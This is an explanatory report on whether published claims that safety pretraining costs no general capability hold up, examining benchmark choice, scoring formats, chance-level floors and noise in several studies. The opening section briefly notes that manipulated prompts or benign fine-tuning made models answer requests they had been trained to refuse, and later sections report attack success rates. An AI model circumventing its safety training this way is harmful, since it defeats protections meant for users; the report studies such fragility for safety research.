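# How far claims that safety pretraining costs no capability depend on the choice of benchmarks and evaluation methods

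## What does it mean to say that safety pretraining costs no capability?

Safety pretraining means making a large language model safer by changing the text it first learns from, or the labels attached to that text. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over hundreds of billions of tokens or more, mostly web text, and acquires most of its knowledge. During post-training, which follows, developers tune the model on sample instructions and answers, and then on judgements about which of two answers is better, until it behaves like an assistant. Most safety work has been done in post-training, and its effects have proved fragile. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a manipulated prompt, or some further training on harmless examples, led a model to answer requests it had learned to refuse.

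Intervening in pretraining may make a model's safety more robust, but it also changes the data from which the model learns everything else. The capability cost of a safety intervention, also called the alignment tax or safety tax, is the general ability the model loses because of it. A gain counts as a negative cost. Several groups report a cost of zero or close to it.

Developers have practical reasons to care whether safety pretraining reduces capability. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Pretraining* that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when its tax is low, which includes both the difficulty of fitting it into an existing training pipeline and the loss of general ability. Some interventions are already routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining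 corpus, and announces filters aimed at individual harms for later models. Developers considering more ambitious interventions have to commit to them before an expensive training run, and the published evidence comes mostly from much smaller models.

There is also some reason to be wary of that evidence. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain a widely used software library for testing models, describe pressure on model developers to choose favourable tasks and to report single runs without their uncertainty. They are mainly concerned with commercial developers, but researchers who propose a safety method also benefit when it appears to cause no loss of capability.

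### What the interventions change

Filtering is the oldest and simplest approach. A classifier or a word list finds harmful documents, and the developer leaves them out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters out text related to biological threats and reports only minor effects on general capabilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. It concedes that this method is still imprecise, because the classifier finds tokens related to a dangerous subject, which are not necessarily the tokens that build a dangerous skill.

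Rewriting keeps the subject of a harmful passage but changes how the passage treats it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) rephrases harmful passages to keep the useful facts and explain why the material is risky. The same study turns the most harmful passages into short dialogues in which someone makes a dangerous request and receives a reasoned refusal, and mixes these into the pretraining text. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) had introduced both methods, along with essays of moral instruction. Tice and colleagues add synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers would want. These make up about 1% of the training tokens.

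Tagging marks harmful text but leaves it in the corpus. Sam and colleagues insert a special warning token into unsafe passages, with a 5% chance at each position. The model learns to associate the token with harmful content, and a developer can later discard any draft continuation after which the model is likely to produce the token. Li and colleagues insert a brief label, safe or unsafe, after every short segment of the corpus.

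Each method could reduce capability in a different way. Filtering removes knowledge, rewriting replaces human prose with a small model's prose, and added documents or tags take up tokens that could have gone to other text. Any of them might also improve capability if the new text teaches more than the old. Li and colleagues trained models of 135 million parameters on statements about an artificial world of drugs and their effects. When they removed every statement that mentioned a harmful effect, including ordinary information about side effects, attacks on the model almost always failed, but its accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. The link between the deleted text and the lost ability is nearly direct in such a small world but much looser on the open web, so the size of the loss there has to be measured.

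### Building the comparison

Researchers usually measure the effect of safety pretraining on capability with a controlled experiment. They train two models with the same size, architecture, training settings and quantity of text, but apply the safety intervention to only one, leaving the other as the baseline. They then test both models on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and average each model's scores across the benchmarks.

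Tice and colleagues' experiment shows the pattern in models near the largest that academic groups can afford to train. The models have 6.9 billion parameters and are trained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline is trained on unfiltered text, one variant on text without most discussion of AI, and others on unfiltered text plus the synthetic examples of good conduct. Tice and colleagues test each model on seven benchmarks after post-training. The baseline averages 49% of answers correct, the filtered model 48%, and the model that received good-conduct documents throughout pretraining 45%. The averages weight every benchmark equally, so this last model's 11-point fall on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, lowers its average by only 1.6 points.

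It is hard to train two models that are alike except for the intervention. Filtering shrinks the corpus, so Tice and colleagues repeated surviving documents to restore its length, which left 453.5 billion distinct tokens in a pretraining run of 500 billion. Their good-conduct model was pretrained on 5 billion more tokens than the baseline. Adding documents also changes the order of all the others in training, which Tice and colleagues name as one possible source of the differences in their scores. Each run took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors, too long for them to repeat runs with different random seeds.

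A claim of no capability loss also depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues compare their method with a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus that its makers had already filtered for quality and safety. Sam and colleagues' capability table includes no model trained on unaltered data. It compares models that received the interventions from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never, and all of them saw only safe text until any interventions began. A result of "no loss" in that table would mean no loss compared with filtering, which may itself have reduced capability.

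### From a model to a score

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, so the tester has to decide how to turn these into right and wrong answers. The table below shows one question in the three common formats. The question is adapted from a school science example in *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models.

| Answer format | Prompt | Rule for a correct answer |
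|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, letters | What is Earth's core mostly made of? A. basalt B. iron C. magma D. quartz. Answer: | "B" is more probable than "A", "C" or "D" |
| Multiple choice, full text (also called cloze) | What is Earth's core mostly made of? Answer: | Of the four candidate answers, "iron" has the highest score as a continuation |
| Free answer | What is Earth's core mostly made of? Answer: | The model generates "iron" itself |

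In the full-text format the model never sees the options side by side. The testing software appends each candidate answer a to the question q in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(a | q) = log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | q, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

The candidate with the highest total is taken as the model's answer. Since every term is zero or negative, longer answers tend to score lower, and testers correct for this in several ways. Some divide the total by the number of tokens or characters. Others subtract the log-probability of the same answer after a bare "Answer:", so that unusual wording doesn't lower the score. The best correction varies with the benchmark. When Gu and colleagues compared four options on 15 models, dividing by characters gave every model its best score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, and subtracting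 the bare-prompt log-probability did so on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

Letter scoring and full-text scoring can give very different results for the same model, because letter scoring also requires the model to match a label to an option. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions. With full-text scoring, Llama-2-7B scored 43.5% and Falcon-7B 40.2%, a gap of about 3 points. With letter scoring, they scored 42.8% and 25.9%, a gap of about 17 points. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares the two formats for 22 models on eight benchmarks. Gu and colleagues recommend scoring every model both ways and keeping the better result, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a developer's report on its own models, follows this rule. The rule makes sense for ranking models of very different strength. In a safety comparison,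 it could mean scoring the baseline in one format and the altered model in the other, so the paper would need to state which format produced each number.

Chance level, the score expected from random guessing, is 25% on tests with four options per question, 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five, and 50% on PIQA and WinoGrande, which have two. A score of 55% is therefore 35 points above chance on CommonsenseQA but only 5 points above it on PIQA, although it counts the same in an average of raw scores.

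In a free-answer test, guessing almost never works because the model has to produce the answer unaided. TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, works this way, as does GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. A GSM8K-style question would be "A box holds 12 pencils. How many pencils are in 7 boxes?", and the grading program would look for 84. Exact-match grading compares the generated answer with a reference, usually after standardizing capitals and punctuation. This works better for numbers than for words. A model that answers "iron, with some nickel" to the question about Earth's core may fail a strict match. Many different strings can express the same idea, which Biderman and colleagues regard as the central problem of evaluating language models.

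The last choice is how to prepare the model before the test. In a few-shot evaluation, the tester puts some solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. These examples can raise the score considerably. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model scored 64.3% on TriviaQA with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Researchers differ on how many to use. Tice and colleagues give none for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 25 for ARC-Easy, while Gu and colleagues prescribe five for everything.

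Fine-tuned evaluations test a model after further training, either on the task itself or on general instructions. The scores from Tice and colleagues are of the second kind, because their models had already been trained on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Few-shot scores measure the model as pretraining left it, while fine-tuned scores measure how well it performs after a developer trains it further. An intervention might in principle lower one but not the other.

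### Three claims in one phrase

"No capability cost" can mean that researchers detected no difference in capability, that any difference is smaller than a stated margin, or that the intervention improves capability. These claims need different evidence, but researchers often switch between them within a paper.

The weakest of the claims is that no difference was detected. Making it requires the gap between the two models' scores and an estimate of how large a gap chance could produce, and a poor experiment makes it easier to reach. On ARC-Challenge, Biderman and colleagues' 95% interval for a typical 7-billion-parameter model extends about 2.8 points either side of the score, and it covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of questions. A real loss of one point on that benchmark would usually go undetected.

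To claim that any difference is negligible, researchers must choose an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest loss they will treat as no loss. Their data must also be precise enough to rule out a larger loss, which they can check with equivalence testing. To claim an improvement, they must show a gain larger than chance variation would explain, including variation between training runs, because one lucky run can make a method look better than it is.

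Suppose the margin is one point. If the data put the true change in the average between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 2, the researchers have detected no difference and can say little more. If the range runs from a loss of 0.6 to a loss of 0.2, they have detected a loss but can fairly call it negligible. A range from a gain of 0.2 to a gain of 0.8 supports both improvement and equivalence. The claims therefore can't be ranked so that each implies the next weaker one, and researchers have to state which they are making.

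Few papers name a margin for the loss they would accept. Maini and colleagues write of "no performance degradation", and Li and colleagues of preserving general capability. Tice and colleagues come closest when they put the reduction at no more than 4 percentage points, but they take that figure from their results, so it is an estimate of the cost. It also depends slightly on rounding, since the rounded averages differ by 4 points while the seven rounded scores behind them give 4.6. The paper calls this tax "minimal", but whether it is depends on how much ability a developer would give up, and the paper sets no such limit beforehand.

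Sam and colleagues make two of the claims in a single caption. They first report no obvious degradation from starting the interventions earlier, then say that earlier intervention seems to raise capability. Their models average 37.2% with the interventions from the start of training, 36.7% with a start after 20% of training, 35.6% after 60%, and 36.1% with none. The hedge is justified because the table gives no error estimates and the averages do not fall steadily as the interventions start later. The model that received them latest scored below the one that never received them. The 1.6-point gap between the highest and lowest averages could be a small benefit of early intervention or ordinary variation between training runs.

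## What evidence stands behind the best-known claim of no cost?

Sam and colleagues hedge their claim about capability, but Maini and colleagues, whose interventions they reuse, make a similar claim without hedging. At NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, Maini and colleagues presented models that cut the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with, from 38.8% to 8.4% "with no performance degradation on general tasks".

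Maini and colleagues' evidence about general tasks is a single appendix table, which gives one score for each of four models on each of nine benchmarks. They published it in the first preprint version of their paper, dated 23 April 2025. In that version's abstract, they claim "no performance degradation on standard LLM safety benchmarks", which, read literally, concerns safety tests. Their meaning is clearer in the table's caption, where they say that the interventions do not degrade general language modelling.

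### Four models and their training data

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They followed the recipe of SmolLM2, a family of small open models from Hugging Face, and kept its learning-rate schedule, batch size and sequence length. Their corpus combines FineWeb-Edu with programming questions and answers, mathematical web pages and synthetic textbooks. The baseline condition, which they call "raw data", therefore uses a corpus that other developers had already selected for educational value. A safety filter has less to remove from such a corpus than from an ordinary web crawl.

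Maini and colleagues sorted the text by giving each passage a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, scored a sample, and two cheaper classifiers scored the rest. Where the classifiers disagreed, the researchers took the higher score to avoid missing harmful text. On held-out passages, this rule caught 95% of those that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, but also flagged some that the model had scored 0.

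The scale is strict at the lower end. Mild profanity or a passing reference to alcohol scores 1, and a brief mention of political or religious beliefs can score 2. Hate speech and violent threats score 5. Keeping only passages that score 0 therefore excludes some ordinary writing, although most of the corpus still qualifies.

The four models differ in what they learned from:

- **Raw data:** the corpus without any safety intervention.
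- **Safest data only:** passages with a score of 0.
- **With rephrasing:** the safest data, plus rewritten versions of passages that scored 1 to 3.
- **With refusals and moral education:** all of the above, plus dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request based on a passage that scored 4 or 5, and short articles that turn such refusals into moral lessons.

The last step adds refusals and moral education together, so the capability scores don't show the effect of each. Maini and colleagues did separate them when measuring safety. After safety tuning and some further training on GSM8K, the attack success rate was 38.8% for the raw-data model and 43.8% for the model trained on the safest data alone. Rephrasing brought it down to 33.6%, refusals to 25.1% and moral education to 20.0%. Filtering alone made the model less safe on this measure, so a finding that filtering doesn't reduce capability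 would be of limited use to a developer. The 8.4% in the abstract appears to belong to a model that also learned from warning tags, and the table has no capability scores for that model.

Maini and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1-8B for the rephrasing, prompting it to write podcast scripts, textbook chapters or conversations suitable for middle-school pupils. In their example, an archive page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a child and a parent. The printed excerpt explains what lynching was and connects it with racism, but it mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. The researchers' early prompts often produced text without important details, so they revised the instructions until more of the information was kept.

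### What moved and by how much

The table below gives all of the scores, with the models as columns. The average weights the nine benchmarks equally.

| Benchmark | Raw data | Safest data only | With rephrasing | With refusals and moral education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 45.1% | 46.4% | 46.9% | 45.8% |
| ARC-Easy | 76.0% | 77.2% | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.8% | 20.2% | 20.9% | 20.0% |
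| GSM8K | 7.0% | 5.7% | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 41.0% | 39.6% | 40.6% | 40.2% |
| PIQA | 77.2% | 75.2% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| TriviaQA | 35.2% | 34.6% | 33.0% | 33.3% |
| WinoGrande | 57.5% | 58.6% | 61.2% | 60.6% |
| MMLU | 27.4% | 27.1% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
| **Average** | **42.8%** | **42.7%** | **43.5%** | **42.9%** |

Restricting the corpus to the safest data lowers the average score by 0.1 points. Scores on both ARC tests, CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande rise by 1.1 to 1.4 points. The other five scores fall, with the largest drop, 2.0 points, on PIQA.

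The model with rephrased text has the highest average of the four models, 0.7 points above the baseline. It also has the best scores on ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and WinoGrande. Its largest gain over the baseline is 3.7 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to. It scores the lowest of the four on TriviaQA, 2.2 points below the baseline.

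Adding refusals and moral education brings the average back down to 42.9%. Six of the nine scores are lower than the rephrasing model's, and most of the net change comes from GSM8K, where accuracy drops from 7.7% to 4.7%. Compared with the raw-data baseline, this model gains 3.1 points on WinoGrande and 1.4 on MMLU but loses 2.3 on GSM8K and 1.9 on TriviaQA. The gains and losses nearly cancel, so its average is 0.1 points above the baseline's.

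Maini and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the rewriting, which they say lets a model keep important knowledge while learning to treat it with care. They warn that training only on safe text risks a significant loss of factual coverage. Their scores give this contrast little support. The model trained only on the safest data scored almost the same as the baseline. On TriviaQA, the most direct test of factual recall among the nine benchmarks, it did better than both models trained on rewritten text.

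One possible reason is that these benchmarks seldom cover the material that the filter removes. A model can answer questions about school science or everyday physics without having read much about violence or extremism. In Li and colleagues' artificial world of drugs, the harmless test questions were about the same subject as the deleted statements, so the loss showed up in the scores. If a filter removed facts that none of the nine benchmarks cover, the average score could stay the same even though the model had lost knowledge.

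The rephrasing model's higher average also has more than one possible explanation. Maini and colleagues took the technique from earlier work in which Maini and others rewrote web text to make pretraining more efficient rather than safer. They used a model nearly five times the size of the one being trained to rewrite passages in a style meant for teaching. Either feature might raise scores on school-type questions even if the original passages had been harmless. To isolate the effect of making text safer, the researchers would need another model trained on harmless passages rewritten in the same way, which none of their four conditions includes.

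### Details missing from the comparison

Maini and colleagues report no repeated training runs, error bars or equivalence margin. The four averages differ by at most 0.8 points. Without an estimate of chance variation, a difference of this size might be noise, or noise might be hiding a larger one. In the main text, they describe the models as performing "comparably", a looser claim than the abstract's.

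The description of the testing procedure is also incomplete. Maini and colleagues don't give the number of solved examples in each prompt or the answer format for the multiple-choice tests, or say whether they corrected for answer length. They also don't say whether they tested the models before or after instruction tuning, though their reference to general language modelling ability suggests before. These details affect how to interpret individual scores. For instance, the baseline's 18.8% on CommonsenseQA is below the chance level of 20%. The model might know too little to answer the questions, or it might know some of the answers but be unable to match them to letters.

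Maini and colleagues also don't fully describe the training mixture. *SafeLM-1.7B*, the description that locuslab published with the released model with refusals and moral education, lists a training length of 600 billion tokens. (Locuslab is the research group's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.) The paper's abstract puts the synthetic rewrites at 100 billion tokens, but another passage refers to a synthetic dataset of 300 billion. Used once in full, the synthetic data would be between a sixth and a half of the training run. Maini and colleagues don't state the share of each kind of text in each condition, or whether they repeated documents to make up for those that the filter removed. It is therefore hard to tell how much human-written text the synthetic documents displaced, and so how severely the comparison tested capability.

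The published settings also list a single random seed, 42, and the paper gives a single score per benchmark. The group may have trained each model only once, but this evidence doesn't prove it.

Other researchers could fill in some of these details themselves. On the project page, Maini and colleagues describe their code, data and weights as open source. An early version of the page offered only the datasets, safety classifier and safety tests for download, with the models and training code still to come. The group has since released checkpoints, or saved copies of trained models, in locuslab's collection *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*. The name of one checkpoint suggests that it was trained on raw data for 600 billion tokens.

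Anyone with the right pair of checkpoints could run all nine benchmarks under stated conditions and compare the models' answers question by question. Finding that pair requires matching the file names to the conditions in the paper, which isn't straightforward. Retesting also wouldn't show how much results vary between training runs, because it would reuse the same trained models.

### How the related studies compare

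Two later studies also report little or no loss and share several of these limitations. The table compares their designs, and its fourth column covers only capability scores.

| Study | Model size and training length | Comparison | Repeated runs and error estimates | Claim about capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens | Raw data against three safer mixtures; nine benchmarks | None reported | No performance degradation |
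| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens | Interventions from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never; no model trained on unaltered data | No error estimates | No obvious degradation from an earlier start, which seems to raise capability |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, about 550 billion tokens | Unfiltered text against filtered text and added examples of good conduct; seven benchmarks after post-training | One run per condition, because of cost | A "minimal" tax of at most 4 percentage points |

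The studies by Maini and Sam are closely related. All five people who wrote Sam and colleagues' paper also worked on *Safety Pretraining*. The names in locuslab's collection also suggest a connection. One checkpoint appears to have trained on the safest data for 60% of the run before the interventions began. Agreement between the two papers is therefore weaker support than agreement between separate groups with separate data.

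Their averages also can't be compared directly. Sam and colleagues' model without interventions, which saw only safe text, averages 36.1%, while Maini and colleagues' model trained only on the safest data averages 42.7%. If the two models do have the same size, corpus and training length, most of this 6.6-point gap probably comes from using different benchmarks or scoring them differently. The gap is about eight times the difference between the highest and lowest averages among Maini and colleagues' four models.

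Tice and colleagues worked with models four times as large and report the clearest loss of the three. Their result doesn't contradict Maini and colleagues', because the two studies also differ in almost everything else, including the interventions and the stage of testing. A larger model might have more ability to lose, or documents about well-behaved AI systems might displace more useful text than rewritten web pages do. The published comparisons don't show which of these explanations, if any, is right.

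Two other claims involve different changes to the data. *Deep Ignorance* tests a filter for one subject, biological threats, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of removing everything from mild profanity upwards. Li and colleagues label harmful text instead of removing it, so their claim to preserve general capability doesn't apply to filtering.

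## Can these benchmarks register a loss in models this small?

A benchmark can reveal a loss of ability only if the baseline does clearly better than guessing. On three of the nine benchmarks that Maini and colleagues used, none of their four models scores much above chance. The models score between 18.8% and 20.9% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing earns 20%, and between 27.1% and 28.8% on MMLU, where it earns 25%. On GSM8K, where a lucky guess is very unlikely, they score between 4.7% and 7.7%. Scores this close to the lowest possible level can't fall much further, even if the underlying ability disappears, which statisticians call a floor effect.

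### How far the scores could fall

Suppose that a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. If the chance level is c, its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives a rescaled score:

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

The rescaled score runs from 0% for a model that only guesses to 100% for one that knows every answer. For the raw-data baseline, it is (27.4 − 25) / 75 = 3.2% on MMLU and (45.1 − 25) / 75 = 26.8% on ARC-Challenge. The table lists all nine of the baseline's rescaled scores.

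| Benchmark | Chance level | Baseline score | Points above chance | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 76.0% | 51.0 | 68.0% |
| PIQA | 50% | 77.2% | 27.2 | 54.4% |
| TriviaQA | 0% | 35.2% | 35.2 | 35.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 45.1% | 20.1 | 26.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 41.0% | 16.0 | 21.3% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 57.5% | 7.5 | 15.0% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 7.0% | 7.0 | 7.0% |
| MMLU | 25% | 27.4% | 2.4 | 3.2% |
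| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 18.8% | −1.2 | −1.5% |

If the baseline lost a tenth of its above-chance accuracy on each benchmark, its ARC-Challenge score would fall by 2.0 points but its MMLU score by only 0.24. If its MMLU score fell to chance and its other scores did not change, the nine-benchmark average would fall by less than 0.3 points.

A model that guessed on every benchmark would average 24.4%, so the baseline's 42.8% is only 18.4 points above chance. ARC-Easy and TriviaQA provide just over half of that margin. CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and MMLU together provide about 5% of it, although they have a third of the weight in the average.

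Those three benchmarks therefore dilute any loss on the others. If an intervention lowers the score by 3 points on each of the other six and the three can't fall, the average drops by (6 × 3 + 3 × 0) / 9 = 2 points. A reader who relied on the average would underestimate the loss on those six by a third. This example is simplified, because the score on GSM8K, one of the three, did fall. The model with refusals and moral education lost a third of the baseline's correct answers there, which lowered the average by a quarter of a point.

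Floor effects also bias the average of the nine scores towards showing no loss or a small gain. A score at chance level can rise but can't meaningfully fall, so an intervention that improves capability can raise all nine scores, while one that reduces it can lower only some of them.

Rescaling makes the problem visible but can't recover what a test failed to measure. It also enlarges both random error and real differences, by a third on a four-option test and twofold on a two-option test. It assumes that models guess evenly among the options, which is only roughly true, since a model may rule out one or two without knowing the answer. The negative value for CommonsenseQA is more simply explained by chance. Gu and colleagues use 1,221 questions from that benchmark. Pure guessing on that many questions would usually score between 17.8% and 22.2%, and all four models fall in that range.

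### Why a model can know the answer and miss the letter

With letter scoring, a model may score at chance even if it can distinguish the right option from the others, because it may fail to match that option to its label. Full-text scoring avoids that step and is close to the text prediction used in pretraining.

Gu and colleagues found that the weakest 8 of their 15 models scored near chance on ARC-Challenge when tested with answer letters, but above chance when tested with the full answer text. They also tested one 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU in both formats throughout its training. Its letter scores stayed at chance level for roughly the first 400 billion tokens, while its full-text scores were already informative. Later, its letter scores overtook its full-text scores.

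Some models tend to choose the same letter on multiple-choice questions, whatever the correct answer is. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was almost always right when the correct answer was A and almost always wrong otherwise. The tendency was much weaker in two newer models, Mistral and SOLAR, and had no significant effect on accuracy in Meta's Llama models. A model that always answers A will score about 25% on a four-option test with evenly distributed answers, whether or not a filter has removed every relevant fact from its training data.

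Testers can check with little extra work whether a model favours a particular answer letter. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, a 2026 study of compressed models, scores every model with full text and with letters, then repeats the letter test with the options in reverse order. A model that can identify the correct answer should still choose it in its new position, whereas one that favours a letter will switch to a different answer.

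Maini and colleagues don't state the answer format they used, but their nine-benchmark average most likely mixes formats, with letters for CommonsenseQA and MMLU and full text for ARC-Challenge. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Pythia-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, scored 50.9% on CommonsenseQA and 31.1% on MMLU with full-text scoring and five solved examples. Maini and colleagues' larger baseline scored lower on both, at 18.8% and 27.4%, but its 45.1% on ARC-Challenge is well above Pythia-1B's 31.4%.

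### A comparison with SmolLM2

The published results for SmolLM2, whose training recipe the safety models followed, help separate the effects of model size, training length and scoring. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) report scores for the finished model, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens. They also report scores for models of the same size trained on only 350 billion tokens to compare web corpora. The table compares the raw-data baseline with the finished model and with one of these shorter-trained models, which was trained on FineWeb-Edu alone. Ben Allal and colleagues give a single ARC score for each model, so the baseline's figure is the average of its two ARC scores.

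| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu model, 350 billion tokens (Ben Allal and colleagues) | Raw-data baseline, 600 billion tokens (Maini and colleagues) | SmolLM2, 11 trillion tokens (Ben Allal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 57.5% | 60.6% | 60.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 41.9% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| PIQA | 76.2% | 77.2% | 77.6% |
| TriviaQA | not reported | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| WinoGrande | not reported | 57.5% | 59.4% |
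| MMLU | 37.5% | 27.4% | not reported |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2% | 18.8% | 43.6% |
| GSM8K | not reported | 7.0% | 31.1% |

Scoring format is the obvious candidate to explain the low CommonsenseQA and MMLU scores. Training length can't explain them, because the FineWeb-Edu model was trained on little more than half as much text as the baseline, yet scored 17 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 10 points higher on MMLU. A general difference in ability is also an unlikely cause, because the two models perform similarly on ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA. Ben Allal and colleagues treat letter scoring as a separate test, and they first remark on their model's above-chance MMLU score with letters after the second stage of training, which ended at 8 trillion tokens.

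GSM8K is a different case, because models of this size usually learn arithmetic late. SmolLM2's average on mathematics tests was 3.2% after 6 trillion tokens and 7.3% after 10 trillion. It reached 22.1% in the last trillion, when the developers raised the share of mathematical text to 14% and included a little material based on GSM8K's training questions. A GSM8K score of 7% after 600 billion tokens is therefore unsurprising, but it leaves little room to detect a loss.

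SmolLM2 trained on about 18 times as much text as the baseline, yet its scores on the benchmarks in the first five rows differ from the baseline's by less than 2 points. Differences in testing may explain some of this similarity, since Ben Allal and colleagues gave no solved examples for these benchmarks and Maini and colleagues may have given several. But if so much extra training makes so little difference to the scores, replacing a few percent of the training text could do real harm and still change them by only a fraction of a point.

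### Which benchmarks separate small models

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures how well 30 benchmarks distinguish between models, using 465 models in all. The main experiment uses models of several sizes trained on each of 25 pretraining corpora. The paper defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores among comparable models, divided by the average score. It defines noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their average. This noise measure is a substitute for the variation between repeated training runs, which takes more compute to measure.

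The signal-to-noise ratio measures the differences between models relative to the random movement of a single model's score. To test whether the ratio has practical value, Heineman and colleagues also calculated decision accuracy, the share of pairs of corpora that small models rank in the same order as larger ones. Random guessing would give 50%. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the ratio and decision accuracy was 0.79.

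The table gives their results for the nine benchmarks in the safety comparison. The ratios come from 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Decision accuracy measures how well the scores of 150-million-parameter models predict the ranking of the 1-billion-parameter models. "Usual score" means exact match for TriviaQA and GSM8K, and accuracy for the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte |
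|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 2.1 | 24.2 | 65.7% | 82.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

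With the usual scores, TriviaQA and ARC-Easy separate the models best. GSM8K hardly separates them, and its decision accuracy is no better than chance. WinoGrande does little better, which matters because the model trained on rephrased text shows its largest gain there. As a rough guide, 25 scores that differed only by normally distributed noise would typically span about 4 standard deviations. By that standard, the ratios for WinoGrande, PIQA, OpenBookQA and GSM8K are weak evidence that these benchmarks detect any difference between the corpora.

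MMLU does surprisingly well for a benchmark on which the safety models barely beat chance, and format probably accounts for this too. Heineman and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions with both answer letters and full answers because their models of up to 1 billion parameters scored at chance with letters. MMLU may therefore be useful for small models if the tester scores the full answers.

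The safety models were larger and trained for longer, so the benchmarks might have separated them more clearly. For models with about 1.5 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, Heineman and colleagues report higher ratios on most of the nine benchmarks, including 14.5 on MMLU, 14.1 on WinoGrande and 12.2 on CommonsenseQA. GSM8K reaches only 3.8 and OpenBookQA 4.8. But the signal comes from open models by different developers, which differ in much more than their training data. Even the 25 corpora differ from one another more than a corpus usually differs from its safety-filtered version. The signal in a safety study is therefore likely to be smaller than in these comparisons.

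Testers can reduce the noise without training another model. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of the last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one, decision accuracy for their 30-task average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Dropping the noisier parts of a benchmark can also help. For example, 16 MMLU subjects had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full set, and their decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher.

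### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

The largest improvements came from replacing right-or-wrong marks with a continuous score. Bits-per-byte measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer:

bits-per-byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / number of bytes in the answer

Suppose the baseline gives the correct answer, "iron", a probability of 20% and every wrong option 5%, and an intervention reduces the probability of "iron" to 10%. The model still picks "iron", so its accuracy stays the same. But its bits-per-byte score for this four-byte answer, where lower is better, rises from 0.58 to 0.83 because the model is less confident. The same method works for GSM8K, because a tester can measure the probability of a reference solution even when the model cannot generate one.

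Heineman and colleagues also fit S-shaped curves that relate a model's loss on the correct answers (higher when it assigns them less probability) to its accuracy. On such a curve, a small change in loss changes accuracy in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the distance from the curve's floor to its ceiling that the model's accuracy has covered. If the rescaled scores above stand in for p, this product is 0.031 for the baseline on MMLU and 0.196 on ARC-Challenge. If the two curves had equal height and steepness, the same change in loss would move accuracy about six times as far on ARC-Challenge. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a model can assign less probability to correct answers with almost no visible change in accuracy.

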